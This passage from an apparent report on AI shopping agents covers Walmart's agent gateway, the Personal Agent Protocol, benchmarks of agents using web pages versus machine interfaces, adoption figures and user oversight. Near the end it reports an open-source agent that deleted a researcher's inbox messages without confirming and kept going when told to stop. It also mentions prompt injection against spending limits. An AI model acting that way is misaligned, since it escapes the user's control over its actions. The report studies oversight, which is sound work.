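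Walmart also uses the gateway to limit what it shares. In an example from Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, Walmart can tell the agent which brand of milk a customer usually buys without handing over the whole purchase history. This protects the customer's privacy and keeps data that is valuable to Walmart away from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

#### Profiles and spending limits

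The first time a customer uses a particular agent to buy through the gateway, Walmart creates an *Agent Profile* for it. The customer must authorise the profile and link it to their Walmart account, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents*. Walmart lists the agent's purchases separately from the customer's own, and the customer can remove the agent at any time.

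Customers can require approval for every purchase or set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, below which the agent doesn't have to ask. Much as in the AP2 example, a $50 limit would let the agent buy the plastic kettle on its own but not the steel one. It's unclear from Digiday's description whether the limit applies to each order or to the total of the agent's orders. If it applies to each order, an agent with a $50 limit could buy the plastic kettle several times without approval.

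The limit is a setting in the Walmart account, so a prompt injection that misled the agent shouldn't be able to raise it. But it covers only Walmart, so someone whose agent shops at five stores would need a limit at each, or one on the card.

#### Terms and returns

Walmart's terms forbid agents from going beyond what the buyer intended, accessing payment data, or using information they don't need for the task. Walmart will block agents that break these rules. It can enforce the rule on payment data by never sending the card number. The rule on intent is much harder to check, because Walmart sees the order but not the conversation in which the customer said what they wanted.

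If an agent buys something the customer didn't expect, Walmart's normal returns policy applies. A customer who wanted a steel kettle by Friday and got a plastic one could return it as if they had ordered it themselves, but might not get a replacement in time.

#### The Muse connector

Walmart planned to connect Muse to the gateway on 24 November, two months after Amazon shut Muse out and in time for the Black Friday sales. Digiday saw the technical manual, which describes how Muse can search for products, fill a basket and, with the customer's permission, complete an order. Muse can also send questions to Walmart's assistant, Sparky.

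Walmart hopes to gain sales from this. Daniel Danker, the executive who found Instant Checkout "unsatisfying", calls outside agents "a growth opportunity" in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. He argues that Walmart's range, prices and delivery speed make it appear often in Gemini and ChatGPT. But agents could hurt its advertising business, because an agent that calls a search tool doesn't look at sponsored products the way a shopper does. A marketing executive quoted by Digiday expects brands to pay for "sponsored consideration" by agents instead. Customers might then not know that a brand had paid to have its kettle considered.

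Walmart's policy is more open than Amazon's, but both companies claim the right to choose which agents may enter. A customer who prefers an agent from a small developer, or has built their own, can't use that agent through Walmart's gateway unless Walmart has approved it.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

An agent maker can't easily negotiate separate terms with every shop. In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Walmart, Shopify and Stripe are among the first partners, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners.

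The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how a session works. The agent starts on the company's website, where it learns what the company offers agents and how to reach it. It can begin as a guest, which might be enough to check whether the kettle is in stock. If the agent needs the customer's account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses a login already set up with the agent, and chooses between read-only and write access. The protocol uses OAuth for this, as MCP does.

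The company decides whether to send the agent to its ordinary web pages, to an MCP server or another API, or to the company's own agent. The session carries over between these routes, so a shop's agent could answer a question about delivery before the customer signs in, and an API could then change the order during the same visit.

The two levels of access are broad. With read-only access, an agent could check when the kettle will arrive. Changing the delivery date would require write access, which might also let the agent cancel the order. Sierra and Meta may later add finer permissions and a way to pay without sharing card details.

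They promised to publish version 0.1 of the specification in October, according to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*. It is unclear whether they did. The design was still changing on 13 November, when the health data company HealthEx (2026) joined as a design partner and said it would help add healthcare's requirements to the protocol over the coming months. In a live demonstration, Muse used the protocol to get an executive at the mortgage company Rocket a preapproval letter from Rocket's agent. This is evidence that a prototype worked between two partners, but it doesn't establish that other companies could build compatible software from a published specification.

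### The shop's case and the customer's

A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is operating a customer's account. An agent that hides what it is may look much like a thief with a stolen password, and a shop that relaxes its defences for one could let in the other. Shops such as Amazon also charge brands for adverts, and if an agent passing for a person loads or clicks on them, the brands may pay for adverts that no person looked at. When an agent misreads the delivery date or picks the wrong model, the shop has to handle the complaint and the return. And a shop that has spent years learning what a customer likes loses much of the benefit when that customer shops through an agent.

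The argument for letting customers decide is that they already have access to the shop. They can log in, compare kettles and place an order in whichever browser they choose, and an agent does the same things for them. If shops could choose the software, they could exclude tools that skip adverts or point out a cheaper kettle elsewhere, as well as assistants that disabled customers depend on. Requiring shops to approve agents also favours companies as large as Meta and OpenAI, which can negotiate with Walmart, over a new developer whose agent may serve the customer better.

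A shop has a strong claim to know which visitors are agents, because it needs to keep its site secure and its advertising figures accurate. Those needs are much weaker grounds for refusing an agent that identifies itself and behaves well. A shop that refuses such an agent is mainly protecting its relationship with the customer, who has chosen to use the agent. Amazon's complaint that agents ignore its personalised pages is an example, since some customers may want their agents to skip those pages.

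But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a shop to admit anyone, and Perplexity refused to send an accurate user-agent string to Amazon, which had already told it to stay out. As long as Amazon turns away every outside agent it recognises, a developer whose customers want to shop there has a strong incentive not to sign the agent's requests.

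## Do agents work better through machine interfaces than through human pages?

A shop that allows agents can let them use its ordinary pages or, like Walmart, give them a separate interface. Researchers compare the two approaches by giving agents the same tasks and language models but different ways to access a site.

### The same shopping tasks through four interfaces

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) is the most direct test for shopping. It tested agents on 91 tasks in four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 real product offers. Some tasks named an exact product, and others described it loosely, such as a compact keyboard for working remotely on a laptop. Others asked for the cheapest suitable offer, or required the agent to fill a basket or check out.

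The agents reached the shops in four ways:

- **HTML:** The agent browsed the shops' pages through the accessibility tree, without screenshots.
- **RAG:** Retrieval-augmented generation means that a model works from texts a search engine has found for it. Here the agent searched an index of all four shops' pages and never opened the pages themselves.
- **MCP:** Each shop had its own server, with its own tools and result format.
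- **NLWeb:** This interface builds on MCP and gives every site the same "ask" tool, which takes a question in ordinary language and returns results labelled with the schema.org vocabulary.

Steiner and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The *completion rate* counts a search only if the agent returns exactly the right offers. The *F1 score* gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here *P* is the share of returned offers that are correct, and *R* is the share of all correct offers that the agent returned. Suppose three shops sell the steel kettle, and the agent finds two of them but adds a toaster. Both *P* and *R* are 2/3, so F1 is 0.67, but the task counts as a failure in the completion rate.

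These are the averages for four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4):

| Interface | Completion rate | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The agents that browsed pages were the slowest by far and read the most text. They took an average of 23 steps per task, including filling in search boxes and checkout forms. The differences in accuracy were smaller. Agents using MCP completed only five more tasks in every hundred than agents that browsed.

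RAG did best overall, but a shop can't simply rely on it. The researchers wrote special functions that let the RAG agent fill baskets and place orders, which an ordinary search engine can't do. Outside a simulation, an index may also list old prices or products that have sold out.

#### What the saving is worth

Switching from pages to MCP cut token use per task by 42%, from 241,136 to 139,569. Steiner and colleagues give slightly lower averages for both interfaces elsewhere in the paper, but the gap is almost the same. The switch also saved nearly four minutes and, at 2025 prices, 25 cents per task.

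Prices vary between models and change often. Nearly all the tokens are input, so using 101,567 fewer would save about 10 cents per task at $1 per million input tokens, or 51 cents at $5. None of the agents used prompt caching, which discounts text that the provider has recently processed, so real bills could be lower.

Someone buying a $44 kettle would hardly notice saving 25 cents, though they might well notice the four minutes. A company whose agents carry out a million such tasks would save $250,000.

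#### Where browsing did as well or better

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the completion rates for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test overall:

| Task | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Find a loosely described product | 60% | 74% | 47% | 53% |
| Find the cheapest suitable product | 75% | 72% | 69% | 65% |
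| Fill a basket or check out | 67% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

GPT-5 did better on the shops' pages than through MCP or NLWeb when the request was vague or asked for the cheapest product. The kettle request resembles both kinds of task. Each gap is only a few tasks, so the results are weak evidence that pages are better for such searches, but they do count against the idea that a machine interface helps a capable model with every task.

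The result for baskets and checkouts also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 of these tasks through the pages, while the newer GPT-5 completed two-thirds. On average, the four models completed about 77% of the tasks through pages and 82% through MCP, a difference of less than one task in 15.

In these tasks, MCP agents used more tokens on average than agents using pages, about 178,000 against 163,000, but they finished in roughly a third of the time. Some tasks gave the agent a product's web address, but the tool for adding the product to the basket needed the shop's product code, so the agent had to search for the code first. A better-designed tool could have accepted the address.

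The test also gave the machine interfaces a better search engine, which matched products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. Some of their advantage in finding specific products may therefore come from the search engine. A shop could put the same engine behind its search box, which would help human customers too.

### Adding tools to an agent that can browse

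An agent can use both web pages and APIs. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent that only browsed, one that only called APIs and a hybrid that could do both. All three were tested on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The API agent beat the browsing agent, and the hybrid did best, completing 38.9% of the tasks, more than 24 percentage points above browsing alone.

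The browsing agent therefore completed fewer than 15% of the tasks, and it was unclear whether APIs would help as much once models got better at browsing. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, ran the hybrid agent again with five newer models. They also tested WALT, a different agent that reads a page's HTML structure together with screenshots. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks that each agent completed:

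| Model | Hybrid agent, APIs off | Hybrid agent, APIs on | WALT, browsing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.3 | 38.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.1 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 | 31.2 | 35.3 |

The APIs improved every model's results by 12 to 20 percentage points. Lou and colleagues attribute the gains to the APIs' reliability and broad coverage of what the sites can do. With GPT-5, the shopping site had the smallest gain of the five sites, from 25.1% to 33.2%.

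Yet with all five models, WALT did better without any APIs than the hybrid agent did with them. Lou and colleagues designed the study to compare each agent with and without tools, not to rank the agents, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that a developer could gain as much from better browsing software as from an API, without needing anything from the site. Lou and colleagues didn't test WALT with the APIs, a combination that would probably have done best.

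#### Which tools help

WALT can also use tools that a language model wrote by exploring a site. These tools combine several clicks into one operation or go straight to the right web address. They raised Mistral's score from 35.3% to 40.2% but lowered GPT-5's from 52.9% to 50.9%. In general, the tools helped reliably only when the model that wrote them was clearly stronger than the model using them.

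Lou and colleagues found that more elaborate tools weren't more useful. Many tools in SkillWeaver, another system they tested, combined a long series of steps for one purpose, such as searching for products and marking them as on sale. Agents never called a large share of SkillWeaver's tools. Lou and colleagues recommend using tools for fixed operations, such as a search, and leaving judgement to the agent. For the kettle shop, "search_products" would be a better tool than "find_best_kettle".

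They describe WebMCP but didn't test it. WebMCP tools run a site's own functions, so they may be closer to the APIs that people wrote for the hybrid agent than to the bundles of clicks that models wrote for WALT.

A similarly named project, *webMCP* (2025), tested its own way of adding structured descriptions to pages. Its shopping example needed 79% fewer tokens, 692 instead of 3,228. Across all its examples, the quality of the answers was almost unchanged, at 97.9% against 98.8%. But the shopping page was small, since the accessibility trees that Enomoto and colleagues measured in workplace software averaged more than twice as many tokens. Using fewer tokens didn't always save time, as logging in took 20% longer.

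*Building the Web for Agents* proposes VOIX, a framework with one HTML element for declaring tools and another for describing the page's current state in plain text. On the kettle shop's page, the second element could list the contents of the basket, so the agent could check them without calling a tool or reading the whole page.

#### The software around the model

The savings in these tests don't come from MCP's message format alone. Two 2026 studies compared MCP with a command line, where an agent types text commands. Both are machine interfaces, so avoiding visual pages can't explain any difference in cost between them.

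*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave several coding agents the same software task. With MCP, Anthropic's Claude Code used 43% less input text than with the command line, while OpenAI's Codex used 16 times as much. Each group had only a few completed runs, sometimes with different models, and the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) also found that, even with the same model, MCP needed more text than the command line for some tasks and less for others. In one set of tasks, Qwen3-14B processed about 4,500 tokens per call through either interface but made 57 calls per task with MCP and 47 with the command line. A shop can shorten the text its tools return but can't stop an agent from calling them more often than necessary.

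### How well agents now use ordinary pages

Agents have become much better at using pages made for people. On WebArena, agents that only browsed completed under 15% of tasks in the test by Song and colleagues and 52.9% in the one by Lou and colleagues. The second test left out tasks that involve several sites, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is probably too large for that alone to explain.

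Results on real software can be higher. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) tested agents on Canvas, which schools and universities use to run courses. Its own agent, OdoBot, completed 76.4% of 45 tasks, averaged over five runs. Another agent, Agent-E, completed 9% more but used 77% more tokens per task. The researchers left out tasks that were too difficult to set up or check, so the score doesn't cover everything people do in Canvas.

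#### Full and partial success

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports two different percentages for long web tasks. The success rate is the percentage of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, and the partial score is the average percentage of requirements it met.

Suppose the kettle task has five requirements: a kettle, a price under $50, delivery by Friday, the right address and only one item in the order. An agent that always gets the delivery date wrong but everything else right would have a partial score of 80% and a success rate of zero.

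Occasional errors also add up in longer tasks. If an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will meet all of them in 0.95⁵ = 77% of tasks with five requirements and 0.95²⁰ = 36% of tasks with 20. The partial score, which is the average share of requirements met, is 95% in both cases. The success rate matters more to a shopper, because getting four details right doesn't make up for a kettle that arrives on the wrong day.

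Benchmark scores also depend on how success is checked. OSWorld uses scripts to check the results of its 369 desktop tasks. Online-Mind2Web uses a language model to judge whether agents succeeded at 300 tasks on 136 real websites. *WebFovea* (2026) describes another automatic judge that agrees with human experts 91.2% of the time. With that much disagreement, a lead of two or three points between agents may mean little.

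*WebFovea* itself deals with agents that choose the right action but click in the wrong place, a fault that a tool call avoids.

### Shops that cooperate

The comparisons between pages and tools assume that an agent can use either one. The simulated shops provided the tools needed for every task. Real shops may offer no machine interface, or one that covers only a few functions, like many of the official MCP servers described earlier.

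Researchers sometimes choose tasks to match the tools they have. For one of its desktop tests, *ToolCUA* (2026) adapted 117 MCP tools for five applications and compared agents with and without them on the 107 tasks that matched those tools. This is a reasonable way to test whether an available tool helps, but the result doesn't apply to the many tasks that have no tool.

Simulated shops also have no reason to turn agents away, as Amazon does, or to decline their payments. Either obstacle could affect agents whether they use web pages or MCP. A real shop might block a browsing agent but admit the same agent through MCP, which would make the machine interface far more valuable than the test scores suggest. Another shop might offer MCP only to a few approved companies, leaving all other agents to use its pages.

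### Visa's test of shopping agents

Even a perfect interface can't help an agent that doesn't know what the shopper wants. On 5 November 2026, Visa published a test of 22 models from 12 AI labs on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV or a laptop. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 990 runs.

The simulated shoppers didn't state all their requirements at first. In one task, the shopper mentioned a relative's favourite TV brand, and the model had to ask about the budget, the video formats the TV should support and whether the shopper wanted to play games on it. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then choose a suitable product, or decline to buy if nothing fitted.

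The models passed 57.2% of the runs overall. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. A model passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time, so a shopper couldn't count on a model that had succeeded once to succeed again.

The models still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper. A model that found the right TV without asking about games would fail, because Visa wanted to exclude lucky guesses.

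#### Why the models failed

The evidence suggests that agents fail mainly because they don't understand what the shopper wants. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) likewise reports that many agents misunderstood preferences or didn't know what to ask.

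The link between asking and passing is partly built into the test, since a model couldn't pass without uncovering everything. Visa didn't explain in its announcement how the models got their product information, so some failures could have come from missing or confusing data. But the test didn't include checkout, payment or placing an order, where missed clicks and broken forms would do the most damage. Most of the failures would therefore probably remain if shops added MCP servers.

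The simulated shops offer some support for this. Through MCP, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made 429 errors, either including a wrong product or missing a right one. Steiner and colleagues attribute the 330 wrong products to problems with reasoning and applying the shopper's requirements, not with retrieving products. For loosely described products, all four interfaces also had similar average F1 scores, between 0.59 and 0.66.

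Even if a machine interface lists the delivery cost separately, the agent still has to ask whether the person's $50 limit includes it, or know from earlier purchases. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find such requirements, which it divides among the request, the shopper's profile and answers to the agent's questions. Researchers can then trace a wrong purchase to the place where the agent should have found the missing requirement.

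Visa plans to extend its test to checkout, payment and placing orders. If it runs the same purchases through both pages and tools, it could distinguish orders that fail because of a bad click from those that were wrong before the agent reached the basket.

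## How far the web has moved towards machine interfaces

Visa's test ended before the checkout, and most figures about agents on the web also cover only part of a purchase. For the kettle shop, there are four things to count:

- **Published:** The shop puts an MCP server online.
- **Reached:** An agent calls the server.
- **Completed:** The agent gets what the person asked for, such as a finished order.
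- **Paid:** The order brings in $54.52.

A large number at one stage is weak evidence about the next. MCP's 400 million monthly downloads and A2A's 150 supporters are not evidence of even the first stage, because a company can download a library or endorse a protocol without publishing anything. Many sites publish llms.txt, but hardly any agents read it. WebMCP's 172 million registrations count tools that pages offered, whether or not an agent called them. The 20% of Honeycomb queries that came from agents are better evidence, because those agents reached a service and presumably got answers. Instant Checkout took payments, but at few shops. Real trade through x402 is worth perhaps $1 million to $3 million a month. Walmart's gateway is too new to have results, and Amazon offers no gateway to outside agents.

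Agents can also spend money without a machine interface. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, pays through the checkout pages that shops built for people.

### Who sends the requests

More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, published by Cloudflare. They say "agent traffic" has crossed this threshold, but the figure covers automated programs of every kind.

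Bots' share of traffic also depends on which requests are counted. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages' HTML in early June, according to Cloudflare data reported in PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026). They made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data. The gap probably arises because a person's browser also fetches a page's images, stylesheets and scripts, while many bots take only the HTML.

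Most requests from identified crawlers aren't made to shop for a user. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Another 36% or more came from mixed-use crawlers, which combine training with search or agent use. PPC Land puts training at 50.6% and search at 10.7% "of the total". These appear to be shares of crawler requests, because they fit Cloudflare's figures and together exceed the 57.4% of all page requests that bots made. If so, less than 3% of crawler requests were for anything else, including pages that an assistant opens because a user asked.

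That small remainder is growing quickly. Cloudflare (2025) found that crawling prompted by users' actions increased more than 15-fold during 2025. The data also miss some agents, because one that works in the customer's own browser, as Perplexity's does, can look like a person.

HUMAN Security, which analyses web traffic, tries to identify agents separately. Sostav's *Маркетологи не успевают адаптироваться к росту ИИ-агентов* reports that the company found agent traffic in October was about eight times August's level. Meta and OpenAI accounted for about 89% of agents' requests, so a few products can greatly change the total. HUMAN Security also found that 85% of agents' requests went straight to product pages and search results. Agents are reaching shops in growing numbers, but mostly through pages that already existed, though the company may see less of the traffic to MCP servers.

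### Visitors sent by AI assistants

Someone who asks ChatGPT about kettles and clicks a link to the shop also arrives at an ordinary page. AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis, cited by Wahba, that the consulting firm Bain made of traffic estimates from Similarweb. Bain's *Agentic AI in retail* adds that, for some retailers, AI provides up to a quarter of referral traffic, the much smaller number of visits that come through links on other sites.

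Adobe, whose software measures traffic on shopping sites, compares how often these visitors buy with how often other visitors do:

| Period | Conversion rate of visitors from AI services |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 9% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher |

Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts clicks on links from AI services to US retail sites. Adobe doesn't publish the share of visits or revenue that comes from these clicks, and it sells a product that monitors how brands appear in AI answers. If 1% of a shop's visits came from AI and converted 72% better than the rest, they would produce about 1.7% of its orders.

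Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found the opposite. According to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), 3.01% of visits from AI services in the five days before Cyber Monday ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits. The companies presumably measure different shops, and the days differ too, so the direction of the effect is less certain than Adobe's numbers suggest. In any case, a person who follows a link and pays on the shop's page hasn't bought anything through a machine interface.

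### Purchases that agents complete

Agents make very few purchases. The fraud-prevention company Accertify found orders by agents at 55% of the retailers it studied around Black Friday, but they made up well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. A Salesforce executive says in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that about 8% of shoppers have ever had an agent buy something for them.

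Growth figures make the change sound larger. Forter, another fraud-prevention company, counted 115 times as many agent orders between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as a year earlier, but that is hard to interpret without the starting number. Stripe reported that agents' spending through its Link wallet rose 95% from the previous Friday to Black Friday. Adobe found that all US online spending rose 245% over the same week, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion a day. If Link is typical, agents had a smaller share of online spending on Black Friday than on the previous Friday.

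State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce* notes that no major retailer publishes figures for sales completed by agents. The often-quoted $262 billion for the 2025 holiday season is Salesforce's figure for sales that AI and agents *influenced*.

### A forecast in the wrong units

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research company EMARKETER that US online sales "completed through end-to-end agentic commerce" will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 *trillion* in 2030. The 2030 figure would require sales to grow more than a thousandfold in two years.

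If all four figures are in trillions, sales grow steadily by about 11% a year. Sales on that scale would also be about the size of the whole US market. SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) cites the Census Bureau's figure of $326.7 billion for the first quarter, or roughly $1.3 trillion a year.

Digiday's figures are almost certainly *all* online sales in a hypothetical scenario, rather than a forecast of what agents will buy in 2026. EMARKETER's own descriptions support this reading. The title of its chart *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026) refers to the whole US market, with 2030 as the date. A note to its November forecast (EMARKETER, 2026) describes a scenario in which agents handle everything from noticing that someone needs a product to service after the sale, and today's barriers of trust and technical standards ease. Lamb, in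 *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, estimates that full adoption would put US online sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030.

EMARKETER's base case, in *US Ecommerce 2026* (Canaves, 2026), is that "AI-driven" sales will rise from 3.2% of US online retail in 2026 to 15.8% in 2030. But the definition that EMARKETER (2026) gave in July includes purchases made through a chatbot's link and purchases in any session that involves a retailer's own assistant. It therefore covers orders that people place themselves, such as when someone asks Walmart's Sparky about a kettle and then presses the order button.

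Retailers' own assistants account for 54.1% of these sales, according to EMARKETER's *Shoppers still buy through retailers' own AI, not ChatGPT* (2026). The rest comes to about $19 billion, or 1.5% of US online retail, which is close to the forecast in EMARKETER's *US Ecommerce Sales via AI Platforms Will Exceed $20 Billion in 2026* (2025). That total includes purchases by people who click a link and make the payment themselves. In a survey by Publicis Commerce and EMARKETER, only 10% of shoppers who used AI usually finished the purchase on the AI platform, while 69% went to a retailer's site or app. The share of purchases that agents complete must therefore be lower than 1.5%, which fits Accertify's finding.

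### What marketers have prepared

A survey of senior marketing leaders by the research firm Gartner, which Digiday reports, shows what companies have done so far:

| Step taken | Share of marketing leaders |
|---|---|
| Adapted content so that machines can interpret it | 61% |
| Monitored and corrected false AI statements about their brands | 42% |
| Tailored product information, prices or offers for agents | 39% |
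| Managed machines and agents as a separate audience | 32% |
| Designed interfaces or workflows for agent transactions | 30% |

A shop could count towards the 61% by rewriting its kettle descriptions so that chatbots recommend its kettles more often. The 30% is a closer measure of machine interfaces, but it can include companies that have designed a workflow without launching it, or whose workflow no agent uses. According to Sostav, 94% of those surveyed also plan to spend more on channels for human customers in the next year, and only 11% were working out an approach to agentic commerce.

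### Why software companies moved first

The clearest examples of agents using machine interfaces for real work are in developer tools and office software. Agents run queries in Honeycomb, for example. Developers have published MCP tools for many other fields, but there is less evidence that agents use them.

Software companies had a head start because many already sold access to an API, and most official MCP servers build on one. Their customers often have the skills to connect an agent or fix a broken connection. Mistakes are also easier to catch and undo than in retail, where a shop that sends the wrong product has to take it back. A programmer can test an agent's code before releasing it and restore the old version if it fails.

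How these companies earn money matters at least as much. Honeycomb can charge for its monitoring software whether an engineer or an agent runs the query, but a shop that sells through an agent may lose the chance to show customers an advert or the $62 kettle.

News publishers have even less reason to provide a free interface. A reader who gets an agent's summary of an article may not visit the site, and the publisher then loses the advertising income. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some heavily crawled kinds of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default on new customers' domains in 2025, and publishers have signed more than 50 agreements with AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so its account favours that solution. Still, news publishers are likely to charge for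 a machine interface.

Public services are harder to assess, because figures on shopping and advertising don't apply to them. A tax office doesn't lose a sale when an agent skips its website, and it could save staff time if agents filled in forms correctly. But it has to be sure who is filing and on whose authority, and it must keep serving people who have no agent. It therefore has reasons to add a machine interface but few reasons to remove the human one.

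### Replacement, second layer or stopgap

Weiss and colleagues come closest to arguing that machine interfaces will replace most human pages. They describe an open web in decline, with people spending only 15 minutes there of every hour they spend searching for information online. They expect programmable systems to handle permissions, licences and payments between sites and AI companies. They don't predict that pages will disappear, but if this decline continues, human visits should keep falling where agents are most active, and some new businesses should open without a website for people. In retail, purchases by agents would have to rise from under 1% of US online sales towards the 15% to 25% that Bain considers possible by 2030 in its *2030 Forecast* (2025).

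Dominic Farolino and the other WebMCP editors are designing a second layer beside the human page, since their tools work inside a page that the person can also use. Walmart is doing much the same on a larger scale, with a gateway for agents alongside its website and app. If this view of the web is right, sites will add tools without cutting back their pages, and most people who shop with AI will still complete their purchases at the retailer. The 69% figure in EMARKETER's survey is consistent with that for now. The prediction would be wrong if most of these shoppers began completing their purchases inside a chatbot.

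The WebKit team wants better pages that serve both people and agents, which implies that separate tools could be a stopgap. Google's John Mueller has called llms.txt a "temporary crutch", although he doesn't extend that view to WebMCP. If they are right, the advantage of machine interfaces should shrink as models improve, and site owners will probably start to abandon their MCP servers as agents stop calling them. Rerunning the simulated-shop test with current models could show whether MCP's small lead in completed tasks and large lead in speed are both shrinking.

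HUMAN Security found that agents mostly visit product pages, which is consistent with machine interfaces being either a second layer of the web or a stopgap. If agents could read its pages perfectly, Walmart would have one less reason to run its gateway, but it would still want the control the gateway gives it over which agents to admit and how much of a customer's purchase history they receive.

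## What people can still see and control

A gateway like Walmart's gives the retailer control over agents. The customer's control depends on the design of each interface. The table compares the ways an agent could buy the kettle.

| Route | Watch | Approve beforehand | Set limits | Stop | Reconstruct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the shop's pages | Yes, if the browser is on screen | If the agent asks | Through the agent or the card | Until the agent presses the order button | Receipt, and any log the agent keeps |
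| MCP | If the app shows tool calls | Recommended, not required | Often, by choosing tools in advance | By refusing a call, if the app asks | If the app keeps a log |
| A2A | Only what the personal agent passes on | If the personal agent passes the question on | Only in the wording of the request | By requesting cancellation, which may fail | In part |
| WebMCP | If the page shows the change | If the agent, browser or page asks | Through the agent or the card | By closing the page before the order goes in | Shop's order record |
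| Instant Checkout (withdrawn) | Final order details | Every purchase | One shop and one amount per token | Until the person confirms | Shop's order record |
| AP2, with the person away | No | The limits, not the final order | Price, shop, product and date | Mandate expires at a set time | Signed mandates and receipts |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Final order details | Every purchase | Planned | By declining to approve | Record of each approval |
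| x402 | If the wallet software shows it | Not required | Money in the wallet | Not after the transfer | The payment, but not the request |
| Walmart's gateway | Depends on the agent | Optional | Spending limit | By removing the agent | Separate list of the agent's purchases |

The table leaves out llms.txt, because an agent can't buy anything through it, and Amazon, because it keeps outside agents out.

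### What people notice in passing

On an ordinary page, people learn things they weren't looking for. Someone looking at the $44 kettle may notice that several reviewers complain about the lid. A machine interface sends its results to the agent, so the person learns only what the agent passes on.

Machine interfaces can offer controls that a shop's pages don't normally have. Walmart's Agent Profiles have a spending limit, and AP2's mandates can also fix the shop, the product and the delivery date. These limits apply even when nobody is watching the purchase, and a signed mandate is better evidence in a dispute than someone's memory of a checkout page.

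But a limit covers only what the person thought of in advance, and few people would set a rule about lids. The records may also be incomplete, because none of the designs in the table requires an agent to list the products it rejected. A person who looks up the order later can confirm that the $44 kettle was within the limit but may not find out whether the agent considered the $28 one.

A person's means of stopping an agent works best when it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. By contrast, if a user doesn't approve a payment in ChatGPT Wallet, the card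 network doesn't issue a payment token.

### Whether people read what they approve

Several designs in the table rely on a person to approve purchases or tool calls. Most evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which people have used heavily for longer than shopping agents.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

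According to the study's text, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), part of the change may have come from some users simply changing a setting they disliked, since Claude Code then asked about every action by default. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which uses data from real coding sessions, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Corrections after the agent had finished were far more common, following about 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterwards works for code, which a programmer can have rewritten, but a shopper who objects after the agent has finished may have to return the purchase.

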